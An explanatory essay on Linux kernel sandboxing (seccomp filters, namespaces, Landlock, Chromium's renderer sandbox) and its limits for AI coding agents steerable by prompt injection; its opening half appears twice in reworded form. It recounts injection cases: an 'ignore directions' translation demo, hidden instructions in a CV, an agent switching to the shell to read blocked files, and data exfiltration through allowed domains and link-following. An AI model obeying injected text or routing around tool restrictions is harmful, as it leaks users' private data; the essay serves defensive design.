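# Linux kernel sandboxes and what they guarantee when the confined program can be steered by its input

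## How a kernel confines a program, and what it means for the program to be steerable

A sandbox is a set of enforced limits on what a running program can do. On Linux, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, enforces these limits. Only the kernel has direct access to files, network connections and devices, so every other program must go through it. Developers built sandboxes for software that handles material from strangers, such as web browsers and document viewers, and for build scripts that they download and run without reading. Since 2025 they have also sandboxed the shell commands that language models issue as coding assistants. A language model's next command depends partly on text it has just read, which a stranger may have written. A sandbox can restrict such a program to a list of permitted actions, but whether that is enough protection depends on what the stranger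 could do with those actions.

### Processes, system calls and inherited rights

A running program is a process, and the processor keeps each process inside its own region of memory. Saltzer and Schroeder explained the mechanism in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) using two pieces of hardware. A register holds the bounds of the memory that the current program may use, and the processor checks every memory reference against it. A single bit records whether the processor is in its privileged state, and software can change the register only in that state. An ordinary program can change the bit only by turning it on and, in the same step, jumping to a planned entry point in the supervisor, their word for the kernel. Modern processors use page tables instead of one pair of bounds, with the same effect.

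A program can compute anything in its own memory, but to open a file or reach a server it must make a system call, a request that the kernel can grant or refuse. In *Ostia*, a paper on sandbox design, Tal Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that because the hardware already isolates a program's memory, a fairly simple mechanism at the system-call interface can regulate the program's access to everything sensitive, including files and the network.

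By default, a process on a Unix-like system carries the identity of the user who started it, and the kernel allows it nearly anything that user could do. A text formatter that a developer runs can read the developer's private login keys, although it doesn't need them. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix call that opens a file. The caller names the file but presents no credentials, and the call succeeds or fails according to who the caller is. In practice, designers give rights to accounts rather than processes, partly because a list of authorized users for each file needs stable names, and processes come and go too quickly. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, pointed out that an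 attacker who takes over an unprotected Unix program gets every privilege of the account it runs under.

### The access guarantee

Goldberg and colleagues were worried about the viewers that early web browsers launched to display downloaded documents. They built Janus, a separate process that watched a viewer's system calls through a debugging facility of the Solaris operating system and blocked any call that its configuration did not explicitly allow. Janus did not restrict what the viewer did within its own memory. Their stated assumption was that an application can do little harm if its access to the operating system is suitably restricted.

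Linux now has such checks in the kernel: seccomp filters screen system calls, Landlock lets a process give up rights to files and ports, and namespaces give a process its own view of files, processes or network. A program cannot skip these checks, because it can reach anything outside its own memory only through the kernel, which applies them. It also cannot remove them later. For example, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), part of the kernel's documentation, describes limits that every child process inherits and that a process can tighten but never remove.

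The promise that all this supports can be put exactly. Let P be the policy, meaning the set of actions that the sandbox allows. For any code c, let E(c) be the set of effects that c has outside its own memory when it runs in the sandbox, counting the effects of any child process it starts. The access guarantee is then:

For every c, E(c) ⊆ P.

The statement covers all possible programs, so nobody has to read the code, know who wrote it or trust the author. It holds for a carefully written program, one with a hidden back door, and one that a language model just wrote.

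The guarantee does not limit what a program does within P. If the policy lets a program write to a project directory, code that empties every file in the directory still satisfies the guarantee. Harm that uses only rights the policy grants is called permitted misuse. It can also come from a combination of actions that look harmless individually. For example, P may include both reading a customer list and connecting to a code-hosting site. A policy that judges each action separately then allows a program to read the list and send it to the site. Unless something changes the policy during a run, the program can perform permitted actions in any sequence.

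The guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base working correctly: the processor, the kernel, the program that writes and installs the policy, and any more privileged program that acts on the confined program's requests. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this base small and simple because its flaws go unnoticed in normal use, when people rarely try the paths that ought to be closed. They also warned that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the proof would have to anticipate every threat. Goldberg and colleagues kept Janus out of the kernel because a bug in new kernel code might let a confined program take over the entire machine. Linux enforces its sandboxes in the kernel, so they depend on the soundness of a very large kernel. In *Sandlock*, a sandbox for commands that AI agents run, Wang and Zheng (2026) explicitly trust the kernel,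 their own supervising process and the program that runs the agent, and they leave kernel vulnerabilities and side channels out of scope.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) is an early study of permitted misuse. In it, a customer runs a service, a program that somebody else owns, on the customer's private data, and the system already stops the service from accessing anything the customer has not granted. Lampson saw two ways the service could still harm the customer. It might do its job badly, in which case the wrong output is at least evidence for a complaint. It might also leak the data to the service's owner, generally without any sign, and preventing this leak is the confinement problem.

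Lampson describes several ways a service can leak data to its owner. It can write a file where the owner will find it, encode data in the bill, which the owner has to receive a copy of, or vary how heavily it uses the machine in a pattern that another program observes. Even permission only to read a file can be enough. On a system where one program's reading blocks another's writing, the lock can serve as a one-bit signal, and Lampson wrote out a procedure for sending a stream of bits that way. He sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not meant for communication.

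Covert channels are one case where E(c) ⊆ P is too simple, because a policy that lists files and destinations doesn't cover the pattern of a program's processor use. Legitimate channels matter more for coding assistants, which have many of them. Lampson's rule for both kinds was masking, which requires the caller, rather than the confined program, to determine everything that goes into the channel. Under this rule, the customer would write the bill, which Lampson admitted sounds absurd, but he noted that a purchase order works this way. An assistant that composes its own web requests routinely breaks the masking rule.

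### Correct, exploited and steered

Suppose a policy allows a program to read and write one project directory and to connect to one code-hosting site. A correct code formatter running under this policy reads some source files, writes them back and never opens a connection. It uses a small part of what the policy allows, and the rest is surplus. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, the policy should not grant this surplus, because a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or an error.

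Suppose the formatter has a memory-handling bug, and an attacker writes a source file that makes it run the attacker's code. That code can do anything in P, including use the connection that the formatter never needed. To do this, the attacker must find the bug and build an exploit that works against this version of the program. Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to get around a mechanism its work factor. They thought it a poor measure in computing because the time needed to find an implementation error is unpredictable.

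Finally, suppose a language model's commands run under the same policy, and a stranger adds one sentence, addressed to the model, to a file in the project. When the model reads the sentence, it may issue the requested commands, anywhere in P. A program is steerable if text it reads can change its actions in this way, without any bug.

The technique is prompt injection, in which somebody places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name a day after Riley Goodside posted a demonstration. Goodside had asked the model to translate into French a sentence containing an instruction to ignore its directions and write something else, and the model did so. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call the attack direct when the attacker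 is the person using the system, and indirect when the attacker plants text in a web page, email or file that the system later processes for somebody else. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV that instructs the system to approve the application. The indirect form is the relevant one for a sandbox on a developer's machine, because the developer is then the victim.

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. Programmers fixed that problem with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs data as a command. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is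 not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database is built to treat commands and data differently. A language model receives both as a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and any distinction it makes between them comes from training. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

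### Where the comparison simplifies

The difference in effort is the weakest part of the contrast between injecting a sentence and developing an exploit, and I would not put much weight on any fixed ratio between the two. An injected sentence often fails. Willison reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had commissioned 720 injection attempts against three of its 2026 models in its coding tool, and none succeeded. He wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any such defence could catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions fetch a hostile package. An exploit that took months to develop takes very little effort to reuse once somebody publishes it.

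## How a kernel confines a program, and what it means for the program to be steerable

A sandbox is a set of limits on what a running program can do. On Linux, the kernel enforces these limits. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every other program must go through it to use files, network connections and devices. Developers built sandboxes for software that handles material from strangers, such as web browsers and document viewers, and for build scripts that they download and run without reading. Since 2025 they have also put sandboxes around the shell commands that language models issue as coding assistants. A language model chooses its next command based partly on text it has just read, which a stranger may have written. A sandbox can restrict such a program to a list of permitted actions, but whether that is enough protection depends on what the stranger could do with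 those actions.

### Processes, system calls and inherited rights

A running program is a process, and the processor keeps each process inside its own region of memory. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) explained the mechanism with two pieces of hardware. A register holds the bounds of the memory that the current program may use, and the processor checks every memory reference against it. A bit records whether the processor is in its privileged state, and software can change the register only in that state. An ordinary program can change the bit only by turning it on and jumping, in the same step, to a planned entry point in the supervisor, their word for the kernel. Modern processors use page tables instead of one pair of bounds, with the same effect.

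A program can compute freely in its own memory, but to open a file or reach a server it must make a system call, a request that the kernel can grant or refuse. In *Ostia*, a paper on sandbox design, Tal Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that because the hardware already isolates a program's memory, a fairly simple mechanism at the system-call interface can regulate the program's access to everything sensitive, including files and the network.

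A process on a Unix-like system carries the identity of the user who started it, and by default the kernel allows it nearly anything that user could do. A text formatter that a developer runs can read the developer's private login keys, although formatting has no use for them. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix call that opens a file. The caller names the file and presents no credentials, and the kernel allows or refuses the call based on the caller's identity. In practice, designers give rights to accounts rather than processes, partly because a system that keeps a list of authorized users for each file needs stable names for the list, and processes come and go too quickly. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for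 Untrusted Helper Applications*, pointed out that an attacker who takes over an unprotected Unix program gets every privilege of the account it runs under.

### The access guarantee

Goldberg and colleagues built Janus because they were worried about the viewers that early web browsers launched to display downloaded documents. Janus ran as a separate process, monitored a viewer's system calls through a debugging facility of the Solaris operating system, and blocked any call that its configuration did not specifically allow. It did not restrict what the viewer did within its own memory. The design explicitly assumed that an application can do little harm if its access to the operating system is suitably restricted.

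Linux now has such checks in the kernel itself. Seccomp filters screen system calls, Landlock lets a process give up rights to files and ports, and namespaces give a process its own view of files, processes or network. A program cannot skip the check, because the kernel applies it on the only route out of the program's memory, and the program cannot remove it later. For example, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), part of the kernel's documentation, describes limits that every child process inherits and that a process can tighten but never remove.

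The promise that all this supports has an exact form. Let P be the policy, meaning the set of actions that the sandbox allows. For any code c, let E(c) be the set of effects that c has outside its own memory when it runs in the sandbox, counting the effects of any child process it starts. The access guarantee is then:

For every c, E(c) ⊆ P.

The statement covers all possible programs, so one can rely on it without reading the code, knowing who wrote it or trusting the author. It holds for a carefully written program, one with a hidden back door, and one that a language model has just written.

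The guarantee does not limit how a program uses the actions in P. If the policy lets a program write to a project directory, code that empties every file in the directory still satisfies the guarantee. Permitted misuse is harm that uses only rights the policy grants. It can also come from a combination of actions that look harmless individually, because any sequence of permitted actions is itself permitted unless something changes the policy during the run. For example, if P includes reading a customer list and connecting to a code-hosting site, a policy that checks each action separately allows a program to read the list and send it to the site.

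The guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. This includes the processor, the kernel, the program that writes and installs the policy, and any more privileged program that acts on the confined program's requests. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small and simple because people rarely try the paths that ought to be closed, so flaws do not show up in normal use. They also warned that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the proof would have to anticipate every threat. Goldberg and colleagues kept Janus out of the kernel because a bug in new kernel code might let a confined program take over the entire machine. Linux instead enforces its sandboxes in the kernel, so they depend on the soundness of a very large kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and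 Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for commands that AI agents run. Wang and Zheng explicitly trust the kernel, their own supervising process and the program that runs the agent, and they leave kernel vulnerabilities and side channels out of scope.

### The confinement problem

Researchers have long studied permitted misuse. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a service, a program that somebody else owns, on the customer's private data. He assumed that the access guarantee already holds, so the system stops the service from accessing anything the customer has not granted. Lampson saw two ways the service could still harm the customer. It might do its job badly, in which case the wrong output is at least evidence for a complaint. Or it might leak the data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. Preventing this leak is the confinement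 problem.

Lampson gives several examples of how a service can leak data to its owner. It can write the data to a file where the owner will find it, or encode it in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It can vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program observes. If reading a file blocks other programs from writing to it, even a service with read-only access can use the lock as a one-bit signal. He sorts these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant for communication.

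Covert channels are one case that E(c) ⊆ P doesn't capture, because a policy that lists files and destinations doesn't cover the pattern of a program's processor use. Legitimate channels matter more for coding assistants, which have plenty of them. Lampson's masking rule requires the caller, not the confined program, to determine everything that goes into either kind of channel. He admitted that letting the customer determine the bill sounds absurd, but noted that industrial purchase orders work this way. An assistant that composes its own web requests routinely breaks the masking rule.

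### Correct, exploited and steered

Suppose a policy allows a program to read and write one project directory and to connect to one code-hosting site. A correct code formatter under this policy reads some source files, writes them back and never opens a connection, so it uses only a small part of what the policy permits. The principle of least privilege would remove the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error.

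Suppose the formatter has a memory-handling bug, and an attacker writes a source file that makes it run the attacker's code. That code can do anything in P, including use the connection the formatter never needed. The attacker first has to find the bug and build an exploit that works against this version of the program. Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to get around a mechanism its work factor. They thought the idea applied only imperfectly to computers, because nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take to find an implementation error.

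In the final case, a language model's commands run under the same policy, and a stranger adds a sentence addressed to the model to a file in the project. All the software works as designed, but when the model reads the sentence, it may issue the commands the stranger requested, anywhere in P. The stranger may have had to do nothing more than write that sentence. A program is steerable if text it reads can change its actions in this way, without any bug.

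In prompt injection, somebody places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name a day after Riley Goodside posted a demonstration. Goodside had asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and write something else, and the model followed it. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call an injection direct when the attacker is the person using the system, and indirect when the attacker plants text in a web page, email or file that the system later processes for somebody else. The indirect form is the relevant one for a sandbox on a developer's machine, because in that form the developer is the victim.

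Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an input such as a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database is built to treat commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so defences can only add a distinction on top. He sees a good chance that programmers will never eliminate prompt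 injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

### Where the comparison simplifies

Exploiting a software bug and injecting a prompt differ more reliably in how they can be fixed than in how much effort they take. A vendor can patch the formatter's bug and the exploit stops working, but no known patch stops prompt injection as a class. The difference in effort is less reliable because an exploit that took months to develop is easy to reuse once somebody publishes it, and an injected sentence can fail. Willison reported in August 2026 that, in a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its 2026 models in its coding tool. He wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any such defence could catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions fetch a hostile package.

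An exploited formatter runs machine code, so it can make any system call that P allows, including obscure ones that help in attacking the kernel. A steered model acts only through the tools that its developers connected to it. If one of those tools runs shell commands, the model can do nearly as much as the formatter, because it can write a program and run it. If the tools only search and read, it can do far less. A model may also carry out half of an injected request and get the rest wrong. Anyone writing a policy should still plan for everything P allows. David C describes the possible impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

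Steerable programs are not new either. Goldberg and colleagues expected hostile documents to subvert viewers through some "security bug or misfeature". One of their viewers, ghostscript, had such a misfeature. It displays documents in PostScript, a full programming language, and gave that language complete access to the file system, so a document could direct the viewer without exploiting a bug.

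*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a simpler case at Tymshare, a computer time-sharing company. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

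Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence. Least privilege would have helped somewhat, since the compiler had permission to write every file in that directory but needed to write only the statistics file. But Hardy adds that the statistics file needs protection too. A user could have named it just as easily, and the compiler needed the right to write it, so even the smallest workable P leaves room for misuse.

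Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a reference the user supplied, and the user had none for the billing file.

David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies, and the comparison is a good one except for the remedy. Hardy's compiler had separate places in its code for the user's file and the company's file, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A coding assistant typically has only its user's authority, but it receives instructions from several sources in one stream of text and keeps no dependable record of whose request a given command serves. David C passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Willison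 and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under a strict version of this rule, an assistant would lose access to the user's files as soon as it read a public web page.

### Which part of an agent the kernel can confine

A coding agent consists of a model, a harness, and the processes that run its shell commands. The model usually runs on its provider's server, where it takes in text and returns text, and it makes no system calls on the user's machine. The harness is an ordinary program on the user's machine that sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls that come back. When a tool call is a shell command, the harness starts another process to run it. A kernel sandbox on the user's machine can confine the harness and the command processes, but not the model. Because the steering happens in the model, the sandbox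 cannot prevent it and can only limit its consequences. If the model ran locally, the kernel could confine its process too, but the model's output would still direct the harness.

Developers often confine the commands an agent runs but not the harness. Wang and Zheng, for example, treat the agent's runtime as trusted. The harness's built-in tools for reading files and fetching pages then run with the user's full rights, limited only by checks in the harness's own code. These checks are easy to put in the wrong place. In November 2025 Willison described an attack by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools refused to open files that the project had marked as ignored, but its shell tool had no such rule, so the model switched to the shell. The developers needed to restrict access to the files whichever tool was used. Saltzer and Schroeder's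 principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and a kernel rule covering both tools would have met it.

Confining the harness poses its own difficulty because it must stay connected to the model's provider, and its normal work sends private data over that connection. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, allowed outgoing web traffic only to listed domains, including Anthropic's. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that files could still be sent to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the list could not distinguish between accounts on the same domain.

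### Private data, hostile text and an outside channel

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says such thefts become possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. Each is a normal feature of a useful assistant, and a sandbox that enforces its policy correctly may still allow all three. He advises removing one, and thinks the outside channel is generally the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, follows this approach by limiting outgoing requests, though injected text can still distort the answers. Wang and Zheng are less hopeful about a single sandbox for coding agents, because a legitimate step often needs all three, so they split the task into stages with different rights.

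Removing the channel also takes care. Anthropic limited the web-fetching tool in Claude's chat product to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This is close to Lampson's masking, since the model no longer composes the addresses it requests. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The designers had assumed that following an existing link reveals nothing, but the choice of link can carry a message. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

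Willison's combination concerns theft, the unauthorized release of information. Saltzer and Schroeder listed two other kinds of violation, unauthorized modification and denial of use, which require fewer conditions. A program that reads hostile text and has permission to write to a project's files can be steered into altering or deleting them, even if it has no access to secrets and no outside connection. A coding assistant can hardly do without that permission.

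## The browser renderer: Chromium's two layers and the seccomp filter

The part of a web browser that draws pages needs far fewer permissions than a coding assistant does. It turns a website's text, images and scripts into a picture on the screen, and a more privileged process can fetch the material and save the results. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, draws pages in separate processes called renderers. On Linux, it confines each renderer with two sandbox layers, the second of which is a seccomp filter.

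### Why Chromium treats the renderer as already lost

A renderer has to process whatever a website sends, including JavaScript programs, so it carries out a stranger's instructions on almost every visit, even without a bug. JavaScript normally limits what those instructions can do, but an attacker who finds a memory-handling bug in the renderer can use it to run native code, which can request any system call. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* explains that the developers restrict renderers because they handle untrusted input and "are likely to be compromised".

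Chromium's published threat model for compromised renderers assumes that the attacker runs arbitrary native code inside the sandbox, forges messages to the rest of the browser and may pose as a browser extension's script. Because the attacker controls the renderer's code, checks in that code are worthless, and only limits that the kernel or another process enforces can still restrict the attacker.

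The design therefore needs at least two processes: a confined target and a privileged controller called the broker. In Chromium the broker is always the browser process, which keeps the user's ordinary rights.

### Layer one: nothing to name and nowhere to connect

The first layer hides the resources themselves from the renderer. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* describes how a small helper program does this at launch. The helper is a set-user-ID program, so the kernel runs it with the rights of the file's owner, here root, no matter who starts it. It needs those rights to set up the confinement and then gives them up.

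The helper first enters new process and network namespaces, so the process can see no other processes and has no direct access to the network. Next, the helper changes the process's root directory, where the kernel starts looking up every absolute path, to an empty, read-only directory. The user's documents are still on the disk, but the process can't reach them by any path. The helper also marks the process so that others can't attach a debugger to it without special privilege. It then drops all inherited Linux capabilities, which are the separate powers that make up root's authority, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. Finally, it switches from root back to the user's account.

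A set-user-ID helper is itself a risk because it runs with root privileges, which makes any bug in it more dangerous. Newer kernels offer user namespaces, which let an unprivileged process create the other namespaces without such a helper. Chromium has used them where available since version 43.

A renderer confined only in this way could still make any Linux system call. Each call runs kernel code, and a bug in that code could give an attacker control of the kernel. The empty directory would then offer no protection. The second layer is meant to reduce how much kernel code the renderer can reach.

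The second layer would not be enough by itself either. Chromium's developers found it hard to work out what a system-call filter permits. For example, they need to be sure that one confined process cannot tamper with another that runs under a different filter. Blocking the debugging calls is not enough, because Linux also presents running processes as entries in a directory, and an ordinary request to open a file there can have the same effect as a debugging call. The first layer prevents this by hiding the other processes. It also cuts off the network, which is difficult to do with a filter.

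### Seccomp, from four calls to a filter

Andrea Arcangeli devised seccomp in 2005 so that people could safely run strangers' computations on their machines. *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* (Kerrisk, 2019) describes the original version, now called strict mode, which allowed a process only four system calls: read, write, exit and return from a signal handler. A process could not open files in strict mode, so it had to open any it needed before entering it. The kernel killed a process that made any other system call. Strict mode suits a program that only calculates, but a renderer also needs to obtain memory, start threads and read clocks.

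Linux 3.5 added seccomp's filter mode in 2012, and Chrome adopted it for renderers the same year. A filter is a short program in the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), originally designed for selecting network packets. Once a process installs a filter on itself, the kernel runs the filter before carrying out each system call.

The manual page *seccomp(2)* lists the data that the kernel hands to the filter, a read-only record of 64 bytes:

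- the number of the system call
- a code for the processor architecture
- the address of the machine instruction that made the call
- up to six arguments, as they stand in the processor's registers

The filter cannot access the process's memory and keeps no record of earlier calls, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "no sending after reading the customer list". A filter can have at most 4,096 instructions and can only jump forward, so it always finishes.

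Each run ends with a return value that determines what the kernel does. From strictest to most permissive, the values are:

| Return value | Does the call run? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kill process | No | The kernel ends the whole process |
| Kill thread | No | The kernel ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | No | The kernel sends the thread a signal, which the program's own code can handle |
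| Error | No | The call fails with an error number that the filter supplies |
| User notification | Depends | A supervising process decides; without one, the call fails |
| Trace | Depends | An attached debugger can change or skip the call; without one, the call fails |
| Log | Yes | The kernel can record the call |
| Allow | Yes | The kernel carries out the call normally |

A process can install several filters, provided the earlier ones still permit it to. The kernel runs all of them on each system call and applies the strictest result, so a later filter cannot allow a call that an earlier one refuses outright. An attacker who takes over the renderer can therefore add restrictions but not lift any.

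### Inheritance and the no_new_privs condition

Child processes inherit their parent's filters, and a process keeps its filters when it replaces its program with another. Otherwise, a confined program could escape by starting a new one.

The same rule creates a danger for set-user-ID programs. These programs often do their privileged work first and then make a system call to give up root's rights. *seccomp(2)* describes how a hostile user could install a filter that makes this call report success without doing anything, and then start the program. The program would keep running with root's rights, and the user might be able to direct it into doing something harmful. This is another confused deputy, which the user creates by taking away the program's ability to make that system call.

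Linux prevents this with a flag called no_new_privs, which the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes. Any process can set the flag, every child inherits it, and nobody can unset it. Once it is set, starting a program never grants a right that the process did not already have, so a set-user-ID program runs with only the caller's rights. The kernel accepts a seccomp filter from an unprivileged process only if the flag is set.

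The switch covers only the rights that a process gains by starting a program. A process that already has the privilege to change its user account can still do so, and any process can still receive an open file that another process, such as a broker, sends it over a local socket.

### Three calls through one filter

*seccomp(2)* includes a complete filter of eight instructions. With the settings used in one of its examples, it blocks system call number 59 on the common 64-bit PC architecture, x86-64. Number 59 is execve, the call that starts a new program. In words, the instructions are:

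```
0  load the architecture code
1  if it is not x86-64, go to 7
2  load the system call number
3  if it is above the normal x86-64 range, go to 7
4  if it is not 59, go to 6
5  refuse the call with error 99
6  allow the call
7  kill the process
```

Suppose a program under this filter tries to start whoami, a command that prints the user's name. The architecture is x86-64, so instruction 1 does not jump. The system call number, 59, is within the range and matches at instruction 4, so the filter reaches instruction 5 and the call fails with error 99. Linux describes this error as "Cannot assign requested address", which is unrelated to the real cause. The filter's writer can pick any error number, and the confined program cannot check it.

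Next, the program writes a line of text to the screen using system call number 1. The call passes the first checks. Its number doesn't match 59 at instruction 4, so the filter jumps to instruction 6, which allows the call.

The third call uses the older 32-bit calling convention, which the same processor and kernel may also accept. Its architecture code is different, so instruction 1 jumps straight to 7 and the kernel kills the process. This check matters because the two conventions number their calls differently. In the 32-bit convention, execve has a number other than 59, so a filter that checked only the number could allow or block the wrong call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls this the biggest pitfall in using filters. Instruction 3 handles the x32 convention, which has the same architecture code as x86-64 and differs only in one bit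 of the call number.

The example blocks one call and allows the rest, which keeps it short but makes it a poor model for a sandbox. The manual strongly recommends an allowlist instead, because a list of forbidden calls needs updating whenever the kernel gains a dangerous new call or option.

### Why a filter cannot judge a file path

To open a file, a program writes the path in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer, which is the address of that text. The filter receives the pointer as a number, and BPF gives it no way to read the text at that address. It can therefore detect an attempt to open a file, but can't distinguish the path to a font from the path to the user's login keys.

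The kernel developers imposed this restriction to prevent a race. If a checker could read the path, it might find the name of a harmless file and approve the call. The kernel would then read the path again to open the file, but a second thread sharing the same memory could have replaced the name in the meantime, so the kernel would open a file the checker had not approved. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and according to the kernel documentation it is common in systems that intercept system calls, as Janus did.

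Register values are safe from this race. When a thread enters the kernel, the kernel saves that thread's registers, and another thread cannot change the saved copy. A filter that checks only registers therefore checks the same values the kernel will use.

A carelessly written filter may check a different value from the one a system call uses, because some calls ignore the upper half of a 64-bit register. On older kernels, a debugger could also change a call after the filter had approved it, and the kernel would not run the filter again. The kernel documentation still lists this as a current problem, while *seccomp(2)* limits it to versions before Linux 4.8.

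The baseline filter policy in Chromium's source code (2013, with later updates) refuses most file-system calls because the filter cannot tell a good path from a bad one. Clone3, a newer call for creating threads and processes, takes its options through a pointer, which the filter cannot follow, so the filter responds as if the kernel did not have the call. The C library, through which most programs make system calls, then falls back on the older clone call. That call passes its options in a register, so the filter can allow new threads and refuse new processes.

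The policy is much finer for system calls whose arguments are plain numbers. It lets a renderer create a pair of connected sockets only if they are local, and it restricts which process the renderer can send signals to.

### Asking the browser process

A renderer that cannot open files or reach the network sends requests to the browser process, which can carry them out or refuse them. For older code that makes system calls directly, the filter can return the trap value. A handler in the renderer catches the signal, forwards the request to a broker and returns the result as though the call had run normally.

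The broker can check a path, which the filter cannot do, because the broker can copy the request into its own memory before deciding. For the same reason, the kernel documentation advises any supervisor that reads a confined program's arguments to copy them first. The filter also lets the renderer use files that are already open. An open file that the broker passes to the renderer works much like one of Hardy's capabilities.

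In this arrangement, the browser process has the user's rights and takes requests from a renderer that an attacker may control, so it could be tricked into misusing those rights (the confused deputy problem). Chromium's developers use several methods to prevent this. The browser process can check a renderer's claim to act for a website against its own record of which site that renderer serves. It can also give the renderer connections that work for only one site, so the renderer has no way to request another site's data. If a renderer makes a request that a correct renderer never would, the browser process can treat it as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down.

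The code that does all this belongs to the trusted computing base. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11682* (2026) records a high-severity flaw in Chrome's user-interface code on Linux that could have let an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process" escape the sandbox. Chromium's designers assumed the same starting point, an attacker who has already compromised the renderer.

### "Isn't a sandbox"

The kernel developers write in their documentation that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". They describe it as a tool for sandbox developers, meant to reduce how much kernel code a program can reach. For rules about a program's logical behaviour and information flow, they suggest other mechanisms, such as Linux security modules. Landlock is one such module, and Chromium's developers say they do not yet use it but would like to.

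Under the access guarantee, a seccomp filter enforces a policy P on any code the process runs. But P consists of system call numbers and register values, while users care about files, accounts and other people's computers. For example, permission to write to an open file doesn't specify which file. Something else must determine what the permitted calls can reach, and in a renderer the first layer and the broker do this.

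Taken literally, the kernel developers' statement is too strong. A process in strict mode can affect only what was already open when it entered that mode, which is a tight sandbox by any ordinary standard. Chromium's documentation also describes a filter that serves as both layers for the GPU process. The statement fits filters for programs that need more access. If a program must open files by name, the filter has to allow either every path the user's account can reach or none.

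### Why the renderer's policy can be narrow

An allowlist of system calls works only if somebody knows every call the program will make. Chromium's developers note that this includes calls made by code they did not write. They recommend running thorough tests inside the sandbox to exercise every code path that might lead to a system call. They can do this because they build the renderer themselves and it always does the same kind of work.

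The renderer's own policy, another source file of Chromium (2013), names fifteen calls on a 64-bit PC and leaves the rest to the baseline policy. Comments in the file give reasons for several entries. For instance, the developers allow changes to a memory limit because WebAssembly, a format for fast programs in web pages, needs them. They also permit three specific requests through ioctl, a general-purpose device call. If the renderer makes a call that neither policy covers, it crashes deliberately, which stops an attacker from using the call and gives the developers a report if they had missed a call the renderer needs.

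The allowlist needs continuing maintenance because the C library's maintainers sometimes change which system calls it uses. Since version 2.26, for example, the GNU C library has used a different system call to open files. Such a change can make a previously complete allowlist break a working program, and *seccomp(2)* warns that these failures may occur in rarely used code that testing misses.

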